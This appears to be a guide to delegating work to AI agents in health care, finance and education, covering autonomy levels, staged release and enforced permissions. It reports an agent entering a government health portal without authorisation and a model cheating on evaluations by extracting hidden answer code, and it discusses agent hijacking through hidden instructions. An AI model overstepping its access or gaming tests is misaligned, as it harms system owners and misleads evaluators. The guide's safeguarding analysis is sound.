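# Deploying AI agents in health care, finance and education: how trust is earned before autonomy is given

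## What an AI agent is, and what it means to give one autonomy

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a patient record, a payment system or an email account. To renew a repeat prescription, for example, an agent might open the patient's record, ask the patient questions, check the answers against the prescribing rules and send an order to the pharmacy. Utah is already piloting prescription renewal by AI. Hospitals, banks, schools and their regulators have to decide how much work an agent may do before a person reviews it.

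*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This simpler definition makes agents easier to count. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. Developers add written instructions, a memory, tools and controls on what the model can access.

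### Chatbots and fixed rules

A chatbot that only advises may run on the same model as an agent, but its answer about a drug dose changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), who documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, write that chatbots often do harm through the people who act on their output, whereas agents can do it directly. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, give transfers of funds and drug prescriptions as examples of actions where an agent's mistake could cause loss or injury. Some products now combine the two. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent answers questions and operates websites from one chat window, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

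Older automation also acts, but it follows rules written in advance. A standing order moves the same sum on the same day each month, and a pharmacy system sends a reminder when the tablets should be running out. Such systems give the same result for the same input and cope badly with anything their designers did not foresee. An agent chooses at least some of its own steps, so it can handle a letter or request for which nobody wrote a rule, but nobody can list in advance everything it will do. According to IMDA, most company deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy. For example, a model might read an invoice while a fixed rule blocks any payment above a limit.

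### Autonomy and delegation

Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person approving the action first. It is easy to confuse with capability, which is how well the agent performs. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a simple program that runs calculations all day unsupervised has high autonomy.

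Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of actions open to the agent, which they call agency and IMDA calls action-space. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can change it, whoever supervises them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this distinction that whether a person must approve an action depends on how the developer has designed the agent's autonomy, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. For example, an approval step may stop a bad payment, but it can't bring the money back once the payment has been made.

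Delegation means giving an agent authority to carry out a defined task within stated limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that it assigns responsibility as well as dividing up work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who authorises her trading agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires, and she remains accountable throughout. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers people who let software use their online accounts, adds that the account holder must be able to revoke the authority and that the agent can never gain powers the holder lacks.

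Limits of this kind are clear on paper, but actual control can still drift from them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that chooses which options to present and how to frame them can acquire real authority even if a manager still approves everything. A doctor who signs a long queue of renewals drafted by an agent may have only formal authority.

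### Five levels, from operator to observer

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea teleoperation. The best-known descendant is the car industry's set of levels for self-driving vehicles. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, each defined by the role left to the user.

At level 1 the user is an operator. The user plans the work, calls on the agent for help, and must approve each action the agent suggests before the agent carries it out. This is called prior approval. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes expert work, where a wrong action could have serious consequences and somebody must be accountable for it. In health care, for example, an agent might draft a prescription renewal when a doctor asks for one, but send nothing to the pharmacy until the doctor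 has signed.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and carry out parts of the task, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over at any point. Feng and colleagues use the example of language learning, where the agent leaves the translating to the learner, because the purpose is to practice, and helps with less important parts.

At level 3, the agent does most of the planning and the work, and consults the user for expertise and preferences. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take over. Feng and colleagues put Google's Gemini Deep Research, which compiles reports from web searches, at this level. They call the user a consultant, which could be confused with the "AI as a consultant" level in a rival scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out. At that level, the AI plays a part only when a human calls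 on it.

At level 4 the user becomes an approver, and hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches a consequential action. For example, an agent might pay a firm's invoices and ask for approval only above a set amount, a threshold IMDA also uses to illustrate this degree of human involvement. Feng and colleagues see level 4 as best for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, but leave open how the agent should recognise a consequential action. Payments can largely be sorted by amount, but there is no such simple cut-off for a patient's reported symptoms.

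The observer at level 5 can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in sealed test environments and in tasks where human involvement demonstrably makes the result worse. Staufer and colleagues placed Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, at levels 4 to 5, and found no documented way of stopping four of the 30 agents they studied. *Defining AI Agents*, by contrast, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how full autonomy is defined, since an agent can carry out one shopping task without interruption and still be far from managing its own activities.

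The scale is difficult to apply to hospitals, banks and schools. By "user" Feng and colleagues mean whoever makes the request, which can even be another AI agent. In a clinic the patient may make the request while a doctor approves the result, and in a classroom the pupil may be the agent's collaborator while the teacher is only an observer. A statement about an agent's autonomy therefore has to name the person whose approval counts. The scale also makes few distinctions about what happens after an agent acts. In retrospective review a person checks every case afterwards, while in sampled review a person checks only a share. Both let the agent act without approval, but a patient given a wrong prescription is much more likely to hear about it under retrospective review.

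### Trust and trustworthiness

An agent's trustworthiness is how reliably it does its task within its limits, and trust is people's belief about that reliability. Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's view that only things with wills can be trusted, while we merely rely on machinery. The looser, everyday sense is enough for decisions about delegation. The important point, made in Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, is that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well.

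People can trust an agent more than they should because it has a good record. Fintech News Singapore, reporting on IMDA's framework, describes the risk that users over-trust systems that have performed reliably in the past. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it. If an agent makes a serious error once in a thousand cases, someone who watches a hundred cases has about a 90% chance of seeing no such error, and will probably come away impressed. The agent's manner can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and Bartoletti and Dawson, in *How to design for trust in the age of AI agents*, warn against cues that suggest more empathy or authority than a system has. Updates, such as a new tool or setting, can also change an agent's behaviour, so people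 may be trusting a record that belongs to an earlier version.

People can also trust an agent less than its record warrants. Tomašev and colleagues note that people quickly withdraw their trust in automation after an unexpected error, and that a single vivid failure may outweigh a long record that is better than the human one. Anthropic believes that people already give agents less freedom than the models can handle. In its data on Claude Code, a programming agent, new users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. I think the agent may have earned some of that added trust.

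The evidence is limited because Anthropic sells the models and because, in programming, a failed test often exposes a mistake within minutes. The rise in automatic approval could also come from growing complacency, although experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%, which counts against that explanation. These figures measure how much users trust the agent, and only a separate test of its work can establish whether it deserves that trust.

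### What makes the three sectors sensitive

Cheng and colleagues list finance, health care, law and human resources among the "trust-sensitive" domains. They do not list education, but it shares most of the features that make the others difficult.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions, such as executing a trade or sending an email outside the organisation, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting the same email. Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that agents took through its models. But Anthropic used Claude itself to classify the calls, almost half of which came from software engineering and at most a few percent from finance, so the estimate provides very little evidence about how often agents would take irreversible actions on a hospital ward.

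The people who receive these services often cannot judge their quality. A patient usually cannot tell whether the dose was right, even after a consultation they could see was polite and quick. Economists call such services credence goods. Satisfaction scores and complaints are a weak check on them, and an agent that writes fluently may get high scores and few complaints while making poor decisions.

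Late results make this worse, because an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone sees the first consequence. Tomašev and colleagues observe that when a result is hard to verify, the person delegating needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. Clinicians, financial advisers and schools also generally owe a legal duty of care to the people they serve. What this duty requires varies by country, but an institution cannot assume that it disappears when software does the task.

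Finally, one system can repeat the same error across many people. An agent that gives wrong information about a drug can endanger patients in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor who makes the same mistake endangers only their own patients. Changing supplier may not help much, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. For the same reason, a second agent that checks the first may miss the same errors. One advantage of this concentration is that evaluators have fewer models to examine.

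The mix of these features differs by sector:

| | Health care | Finance | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the harm be undone? | Often not: a wrong drug can injure within hours | Sometimes: a bank may recover a wrong payment | Partly: a pupil can relearn a topic but loses the time |
| Can the person judge the service? | Rarely, for a diagnosis or a dose | Yes for a payment, rarely for investment advice | Rarely, and a young child hardly at all |
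| When does an error show? | Within hours, or after years for a missed diagnosis | Within days for a payment, after decades for a pension | Perhaps not for a year, when an exam reveals it |
| Who usually owes the duty? | The clinician and the provider | The bank or adviser | The school and its staff |
| How might one error spread? | The same unsafe dose in many clinics | The same bad trade or refusal in many accounts | The same misconception in many classrooms |

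Risks can differ as much within a sector as between sectors. Booking a medical appointment carries little danger, while a payment to a fraudster is as irreversible as many medical errors once the fraudster has emptied the receiving account. The timing of harm also affects which checks are useful. A review at the end of the week comes too late for a drug that injures within hours, but it may be adequate for a payment that the bank can still recall. In teaching, even a careful review of each lesson may miss problems that appear only when somebody measures what the pupils have learned.

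### The order of the decision

An institution considering an agent first has to decide whether to delegate now, in stages or not at all. If it goes ahead, it chooses a task and sets limits, including which cases the agent must hand to a person (escalation) and when it may not act, whatever its judgement (hard stops). The institution then tests the agent. This can include a silent trial, in which the agent decides on real cases and the institution records the decisions without carrying them out. Next, it releases the agent in stages, usually requiring prior approval at the start and lighter review later. It then has to calculate how much its results prove and find out whether its human reviewers catch errors or approve decisions without checking them. It needs those answers before it can sensibly widen the agent's authority, pause it or withdraw it. By then, it also needs to have settled who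 is responsible for any harm.

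## Decide whether to delegate now, in stages or not at all

An institution can let an agent act alone from the first day, supervise it at first and relax the supervision later, or keep the task with people. The argument for the middle course has four premises:

1. An agent that can do a task may not do it reliably.
2. An error by one agent is likely to recur wherever the same agent runs.
3. Agents sometimes exceed the authority that people have given them.
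4. Some harms are irreversible, so it is worth learning about an agent while a person can still stop its mistakes.

On this view, an agent earns autonomy through a record of supervised work. The premises are fairly sound, but they are not enough to decide whether or when to delegate, because supervision costs money and some people may go without a service during the supervised period.

### Capability and reliability

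METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much agents can do. It gives agents over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. At the 80% horizon, it is predicted to succeed four times in five.

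Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its 80% horizon was only a little over three hours, according to a second-hand figure in Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the tasks by about four-fifths.

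Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for a prescribing agent. METR gives no 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results, and extending this method gives a rough estimate. With task length on a logarithmic scale, such a curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons reaches 99% success at tasks of about four minutes and 99.99% at tasks of less than a second. These figures lie far outside the data and shouldn't be taken literally, but a 16-hour horizon is clearly no evidence that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 cases. However, many failures are harmless, such as when an agent gives up and hands the case to a person.

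Newer tests have not produced a more reliable estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder reports time horizon estimates from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated. METR considers none of them reliable. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or more. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one that required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

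Figures from real work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that the research institute Epoch AI expects of an employee. Few of METR's tasks include penalties for mistakes, which may partly explain the gap. METR acknowledges this limitation, and Witkin emphasises it in *Against the METR graph*. Mistakes in a software test often only waste time, but an agent that prescribes the wrong drug may injure someone before it can correct the error.

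Averages can also hide tasks that an agent does very well. METR found that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A clinic might therefore find a narrow job that an agent does reliably despite a poor general record, but only testing the agent on that job would show this.

### The same error in many places

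Suppose an agent renews 10,000 prescriptions a week and overlooks a drug interaction that affects one patient in 500. It endangers 20 patients a week, or 200 if the clinic takes ten weeks to notice. If the clinic had started with 500 renewals a week, it would have endangered 10 patients in those ten weeks. But the fault would be harder to spot among so few cases, so a small launch protects patients mainly when somebody checks the agent's decisions.

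An agent may make a given mistake only some of the time, because language models can respond differently to similar situations, as Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. One correction can also fix every copy of an agent, whereas a thousand doctors with the same misconception would each have to unlearn it. Shared errors are a good reason to look for faults early, but they do not prove that an agent does more harm overall than the people it replaces.

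### Agents that exceed their authority

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

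The Australian authorities took almost 12 weeks to hear of the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent entered the portal on 19 June and OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after retrospectively reviewing billions of runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency noticed the email the next day. The government has since set up a taskforce, and the incident has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

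The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a product sold to a hospital would behave this way. But it shows that an agent given a harmless task can enter a system without authorisation, and that both its developer and the system's owner can miss this for weeks. Tests have found similar behaviour on a smaller scale. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes used methods that the task disallowed, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

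Starting under supervision can expose frequent overreach of this kind but may easily miss a rare case. A reviewer who saw only the agent's finished report on medical spending might have found nothing wrong. Supervision therefore has to cover the agent's actions as well as its conclusions, and the institution still needs technical limits on the agent's access at every stage.

### Irreversible harm and the value of learning

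Switching off an agent that performs badly does not undo the harm it has already done, such as a patient's injury from a drug. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". A supervised start has option value because the institution learns how often the agent errs while reviewers are still stopping its errors. Whether this justifies a supervised start depends on how large the benefit is compared with the drawbacks.

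Suppose delegation saves $20 a case and a serious error costs $200,000, including the harm to the patient. Over 10,000 cases, delegation saves $200,000, so a single additional serious error cancels the saving. Delegation therefore has a net benefit only if the agent's serious error rate exceeds that of the present service by less than 1 in 10,000.

At the start, the institution does not know the agent's excess. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is good, with an excess of 1 in 50,000, and a 20% chance that it is bad, with an excess of 1 in 1,000. After the cost of errors, a good agent gains $16 a case and a bad one loses $180. Delegating now would lose about $23 a case on average, even though the agent is probably good.

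Suppose the institution expects 110,000 cases and can require prior approval for the first 10,000. Review cancels the $20 saving and costs another $5 a case. For simplicity, assume reviewers catch every additional serious error and 10,000 cases are enough to distinguish the two agents. Over those cases, the bad agent would make about ten additional serious errors and the good one probably none.

| Choice | Expected gain or loss |
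|---|---|
| Keep the present service | $0 |
| Delegate all 110,000 cases, whatever happens | Loss of $2.55 million |
| Delegate at once, and withdraw a bad agent after 10,000 cases | Gain of $1.05 million |
| Supervise the first 10,000 cases, then delegate only to a good agent | Gain of $1.23 million |

The supervised start is best because reviewers prevent an average of $432,000 in losses from errors, while review and lost savings cost $250,000. Delegating at once and watching for trouble would be cheaper if the chance of a bad agent were below about 11% and the institution could detect errors without reviewing every case. The supervised start would also lose its advantage if reviewers approved everything. A real institution would probably need more than 10,000 cases to prove a rate this low.

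The calculation also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. The clinic may keep the $20 while the patient suffers the injury, so a patient could reasonably object to the arrangement even if it is profitable on average.

An agent that books appointments can usually start at once, because its mistakes are minor and easy to correct. Prescription renewals are better delegated in stages, because a reviewer can often recognise an unsafe renewal before the patient takes the drug. But if an error takes years to appear and reviewers can't recognise it when they see the decision, the institution learns very little from a supervised period. It should keep the task with people until it has a better way to check the work.

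### The cost of delay

People who think delegation is moving too slowly often compare AI agents with no service at all. A patient may have no doctor, a saver may be unable to afford an adviser, and a pupil who falls behind may have no tutor. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* argues that AI renewals make care more affordable and that federal approval could delay them for years. It adds that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system granted. That is encouraging, but the figure doesn't show whether the other 9% were dangerous or just choices that another doctor might have made.

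Human professionals also make mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose full autonomy, accept that mood, hunger and tiredness make people inconsistent but not agents. If regulators demand near-perfection from agents but accept a much lower standard from the present service, some patients will suffer harm that an agent would have prevented. These patients are easy to overlook, because an injury caused by an agent may make the news, while someone who runs out of medicine before an appointment probably won't.

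The break-even calculation can take this into account. If the present service makes a serious error in 1 case in 2,000, an agent could make 6 in 10,000 and still break even. If there is no present service, the agent's benefit is the treatment itself instead of a $20 saving. If that treatment is worth $200 to a patient, the break-even point rises to 1 serious error in 1,000 cases. Even the bad agent in the example would do no net harm, and the good one would be worth $196 a case. Supervision that slows the service would then deprive patients of much of this benefit, especially if the reviewers have to be the doctors the area lacks.

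I think this is the most persuasive objection to staging, but it applies to fewer cases than its supporters suggest. Patients in Utah still need a doctor for a new prescription, so the programme mostly saves a repeat visit for people who already have some access to care. Where there is no doctor, an agent has nobody to refer difficult cases to, and a patient injured by an error may find no treatment, so each error does more harm. An institution can reduce the harm from delay by starting where the need is greatest and by replacing prior approval with retrospective review as soon as the results allow, but it cannot compensate the people who go without in the meantime.

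### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues take the opposite position, that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They distinguish five levels of agent by how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. They call only the fifth level fully autonomous, where the model can write and run new code beyond limits set in advance, which could let a system override human control.

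They argue more broadly that risk grows with each transfer of control. An inaccurate model may choose the wrong tool, and later steps then build on the mistake. A third party who hijacks an agent can use it to extract confidential information, and misplaced trust makes people slower to notice. They conclude that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

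A prescribing agent with a fixed set of tools would fall below their top level of autonomy even if nobody approved its decisions, so their conclusion is compatible with much of the delegation that hospitals, banks and schools are considering. Their claim that risk grows with autonomy is more relevant because it applies to every stage of a release. They base it on a review of products and literature that does not measure how often each harm occurs, and they accept that some benefits, such as the help a user receives, also increase with autonomy. The claim is therefore a reason to demand evidence at each step, but an institution can't use it to determine how much autonomy is too much.

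Staging addresses part of this concern, since the institution keeps its limits and its ability to stop. But each good result becomes an argument for less supervision, and an institution that has invested in an agent may never regard any result as a reason to stop. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, describes this worry in Reason as a slippery slope from prescriptions to diagnostic tests. Setting a permanent limit on the agent's autonomy before the first stage would help, as would requiring a separate decision for any new task.

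### The comparison with trainee doctors

Medicine already grants independence in steps. Many training programmes divide a doctor's job into entrustable professional activities, which are tasks that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is ready. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* describes the usual five-level scale. The trainee first observes, then works under direct supervision, then with a supervisor available on request. At the fourth level, the supervisor stays at a distance or checks the work afterwards, and at the fifth, the trainee supervises others. For AI agents, the first four levels roughly correspond to silent trials, prior approval, escalation and retrospective review.

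Supervisors grant this independence for a particular task and patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a supervisor who might let a student work alone when interviewing a 29-year-old with a cough, but reconsider for a 49-year-old who also has chest pain. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* extends the approach to AI, and warns that a model may pass examination questions yet fail to handle local protocols or incomplete information. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania is among the experts who want AI prescribers to meet rigorous standards similar to those for doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

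The comparison is useful for breaking up a job and matching supervision to risk. But supervisors often make these decisions implicitly and under pressure to meet the service's needs. A hospital that is short of staff could loosen its supervision of an agent for the same bad reason.

Agents are very unlike trainees in other respects. A developer can change an agent overnight, while a surgeon's skills and habits normally change slowly. An agent's skills may also generalise less well. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 35% of those for launching it. A person who could do one well would probably be competent at the other. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, rejects the related comparison of an agent with a "synthetic employee".

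An agent's character is also hard to judge. According to *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, which covers the training of medical physicists, supervisors consider whether trainees report results honestly, admit mistakes and know when to seek help. In judging this, they can draw on long experience of how people behave. The cheating that METR recorded suggests that an institution should test an agent for these qualities separately rather than infer them from good work.

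Supervision also serves a different purpose for agents than for trainees. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* found that micromanagement leaves trainees badly prepared for independent practice, while too little supervision makes their work unsafe. Trainees eventually have to work alone, and they learn by doing so, but an agent does not necessarily improve by handling more cases and never has to work alone. A hospital can therefore keep requiring approval before an agent acts for as long as the errors this prevents justify the cost and delay.

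## Choose the task and set its limits

A job such as renewing a prescription consists of several actions, and an agent may be fit to do some of them alone but not others. The institution should list every action the agent would take, including what it would do when something goes wrong, and decide for each one whether the agent may do it alone.

### Rating each action

Five questions help to rate an action:

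1. How severe is the worst harm that a mistake could plausibly cause?
2. Can anyone undo the harm?
3. How soon would the error show?
4. Can somebody check the result cheaply?
5. How vulnerable is the person affected?

Severity comes first, because the other answers hardly matter if the worst outcome is trivial. Nobody can unsend a duplicate appointment reminder, but it does almost no harm. When the harm could be severe, the other answers help show which safeguards would work. If nobody can undo the harm, the check has to come before the action. If errors take months to show, an absence of complaints is little evidence that the agent is working correctly. If a check is quick, such as comparing a renewed dose with the previous one, it is practical to review every case. Vulnerability matters because a mistake may do more harm to a frail patient or a customer with no other savings, and a young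 child is less likely to notice it.

IMDA describes how the software company Dayos rated its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer later audits a selection. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licensing costs but gives no error rate.

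Its rating of password resets as fully reversible is also questionable. An engineer can reset a password again but cannot take back files that an impostor copied in the meantime. A reversibility rating has to cover an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

### Why the riskiest action sets the permission

Suppose a clinic divides renewals into ten actions and rates each from 1 (harmless) to 5 (grave). Sending the order scores 5 and would account for almost all the serious harm. The other nine actions score 1, so the average is only 1.4, which makes the agent appear to need little supervision. Listing ten more harmless steps would lower the average to 1.2 without making patients any safer.

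An agent with access to all ten actions could take the riskiest one by mistake, or because an attacker has hijacked it. To guard against this, the clinic can restrict everything the agent does, or it can withhold that action and give the agent more freedom with the rest. Withholding the action is usually better because the clinic keeps much of the time saved on the safer steps.

Some actions are also riskier in combination. An agent that can read medical records and send emails could leak a record, even if each action seems safe by itself. So the clinic should rate the combinations too.

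### Kinds of permission

There are five kinds of permission, from the narrowest to the widest:

- **Read.** The agent can look at information but change nothing. Reading can still breach confidentiality, so access should cover only the patient, customer or pupil whose case is open.
- **Propose.** The agent drafts a decision, and a person carries it out using their own access.
- **Act after prior approval.** The agent can carry out the action, but the system holds it until a person approves.
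- **Act within limits.** The agent acts without approval inside set bounds, and a person reviews all or some of the cases afterwards.
- **Act freely.** Nothing restricts the agent except what its tools can do.

If the approval step fails, an agent built to act after approval could send something to the pharmacy without the doctor's approval, while an agent that can only propose could not. The two may look the same to a busy doctor, who clicks a button in both cases. Letting an agent act without approval suits trivial actions, such as rewriting its own draft, but is hard to justify for anything that directly affects a patient, customer or pupil.

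An agent can hold a different permission for each action. A clinic might let it question patients within limits but only propose renewals.

### The limits themselves

Security engineers start from the principle of least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines as the minimum privilege necessary for a stated function. The principle is hard to apply to agents because one model can perform so many functions. Agents may also pick a more powerful tool than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) investigates this problem and proposes training agents to treat greater access as a last resort. A hospital that buys its agent can rarely retrain the model, but it can choose not to give the agent the more powerful tool.

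A list of the drugs, accounts or assignments that the agent may handle is safer than a list of those it may not, because a new drug that nobody has considered stays off limits.

An agent's payments should be capped in frequency as well as size. An agent limited to $500 per payment can still pay out $100,000 in 200 payments. With a daily cap, the largest possible loss is roughly the cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices the error, so a cap of $1,000 a day and a delay of three days would put $3,000 at risk. The cap should be lower where errors take longer to show.

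Permissions should also have an expiry date, so that an agent everyone has forgotten does not keep its access.

The institution also has to set escalation conditions and hard stops, and one condition can serve as both. For example, in the renewal pilot that the Utah Department of Commerce oversees with the company Legion, a patient who shows signs of suicidality goes straight to a clinician. Someone has to be available to take these cases. IMDA advises that systems deny an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. That is sensible for most payments, but a patient about to run out of medicine also needs another way to get it.

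The agent should have its own credentials. If it uses a doctor's login, it gains all the doctor's permissions, and nobody can tell from the records which of them acted. Separate credentials also let the hospital cut off the agent's access without locking out the doctor.

Finally, a complete log should record what the agent opened, proposed and did, who approved it, and what the system blocked. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The agent's explanation of its reasoning cannot replace the log, since IMDA warns that such explanations may not match the agent's actual reasoning.

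A payroll agent at the data company Terminal 3, another of IMDA's examples, combines several of these limits. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the most it can transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs anything outside it. The agent receives only reference codes, not salaries or bank details. The limit on the total would not stop the agent from sending the right amount to the wrong account, so a payroll agent also needs a list of approved accounts.

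### Limits that exist only as instructions

The main mistake is to write a limit into the model's instructions without enforcing it in the surrounding system. A clinic might tell its agent never to renew an opioid, but connect it to a prescribing system that accepts orders for any drug. The model will probably obey most of the time, but it may misread a drug name, lose track of the instruction during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction that someone has hidden in a document.

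*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" requests and advises against relying on them when software could enforce the same limit. In this example, the prescribing system itself should reject any order for a drug not on the list. Similarly, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a data-reading role that cannot use writing or messaging tools, even if the agent's plan or prompt includes them. In a partly simulated benchmark, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when commands ran directly, but 7.7% of the time when commands had to pass through controls outside the model.

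Fixed rules cannot enforce every limit. A rule can block a payment above $500, but it cannot reliably detect danger in a patient's description of feeling low. IMDA accepts that a model may be the better safeguard where fixed rules cannot define the risk. A clinic can still enforce part of the limit by asking every patient directly about suicidal thoughts and automatically stopping the renewal if the answer is yes. The remaining cases depend on the model's judgement, so they need closer human review.

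Enforcement also does not correct a badly chosen limit. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that existing work has not solved the problem of specifying the right policy. Even a good policy only restricts how much harm an agent can do and does not make its decisions correct. An agent can respect every limit and still renew a permitted drug for a patient who should no longer take it.

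### Three jobs compared

The table lists cautious starting permissions for an agent with no record of supervised work. The doctor gives approval for the prescription, the customer for the savings and the teacher for the essay.

| | Renew a prescription | Move a customer's savings | Mark a coursework essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest action | Sending the order to the pharmacy | Sending money to another bank | Recording a mark that counts towards a grade |
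| Worst plausible harm | Lasting injury or death | Loss of most of the savings | Loss of a place on a course |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often not | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Yes, until somebody relies on the grade |
| When does an error show? | Within hours, or after months | When the customer next checks the account | Perhaps never, unless the pupil appeals |
| Is it cheap to check? | Usually, against the patient's record | Usually, against the customer's instructions | No, somebody has to read the essay |
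| How vulnerable is the person? | Ill, and rarely able to judge a dose | Varies, but some have no other savings | Often young, and unlikely to challenge a mark |
| May read | This patient's medicines, allergies and test results | This customer's balances and instructions, and current interest rates | The essay without the pupil's name, and the mark scheme |
| May propose | A renewal at the same dose, or a referral to the doctor | A transfer, with its fees and any loss of access | A mark for each criterion, with comments |
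| May do after prior approval | Send the renewal to the pharmacy | Transfer money to the customer's own account at another bank | Record the mark and release the comments |
| May do alone, within limits | Ask the set questions and book an appointment | Move a capped monthly sum between the customer's instant-access accounts | Check the word count and report missing pages |
| May never do | Start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug | Pay anyone else, add a payee or raise its own cap | Decide a misconduct case or change a released mark |

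The savings agent can move money on its own only between instant-access accounts. A transfer into a fixed-term account could lock the money away for years, so it can be hard to reverse even within the same bank.

Essay marking carries the least severe harm of the three tasks but may be the hardest to delegate usefully. A doctor can often check a routine prescription renewal quickly, but to check a mark properly a teacher has to read and judge the essay afresh, which takes nearly as long as marking it. If teachers approve marks without reading the essays, the school saves time but loses the protection of their review. The school might do better to use the agent to comment on early drafts, where a poor judgement does less damage.

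### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

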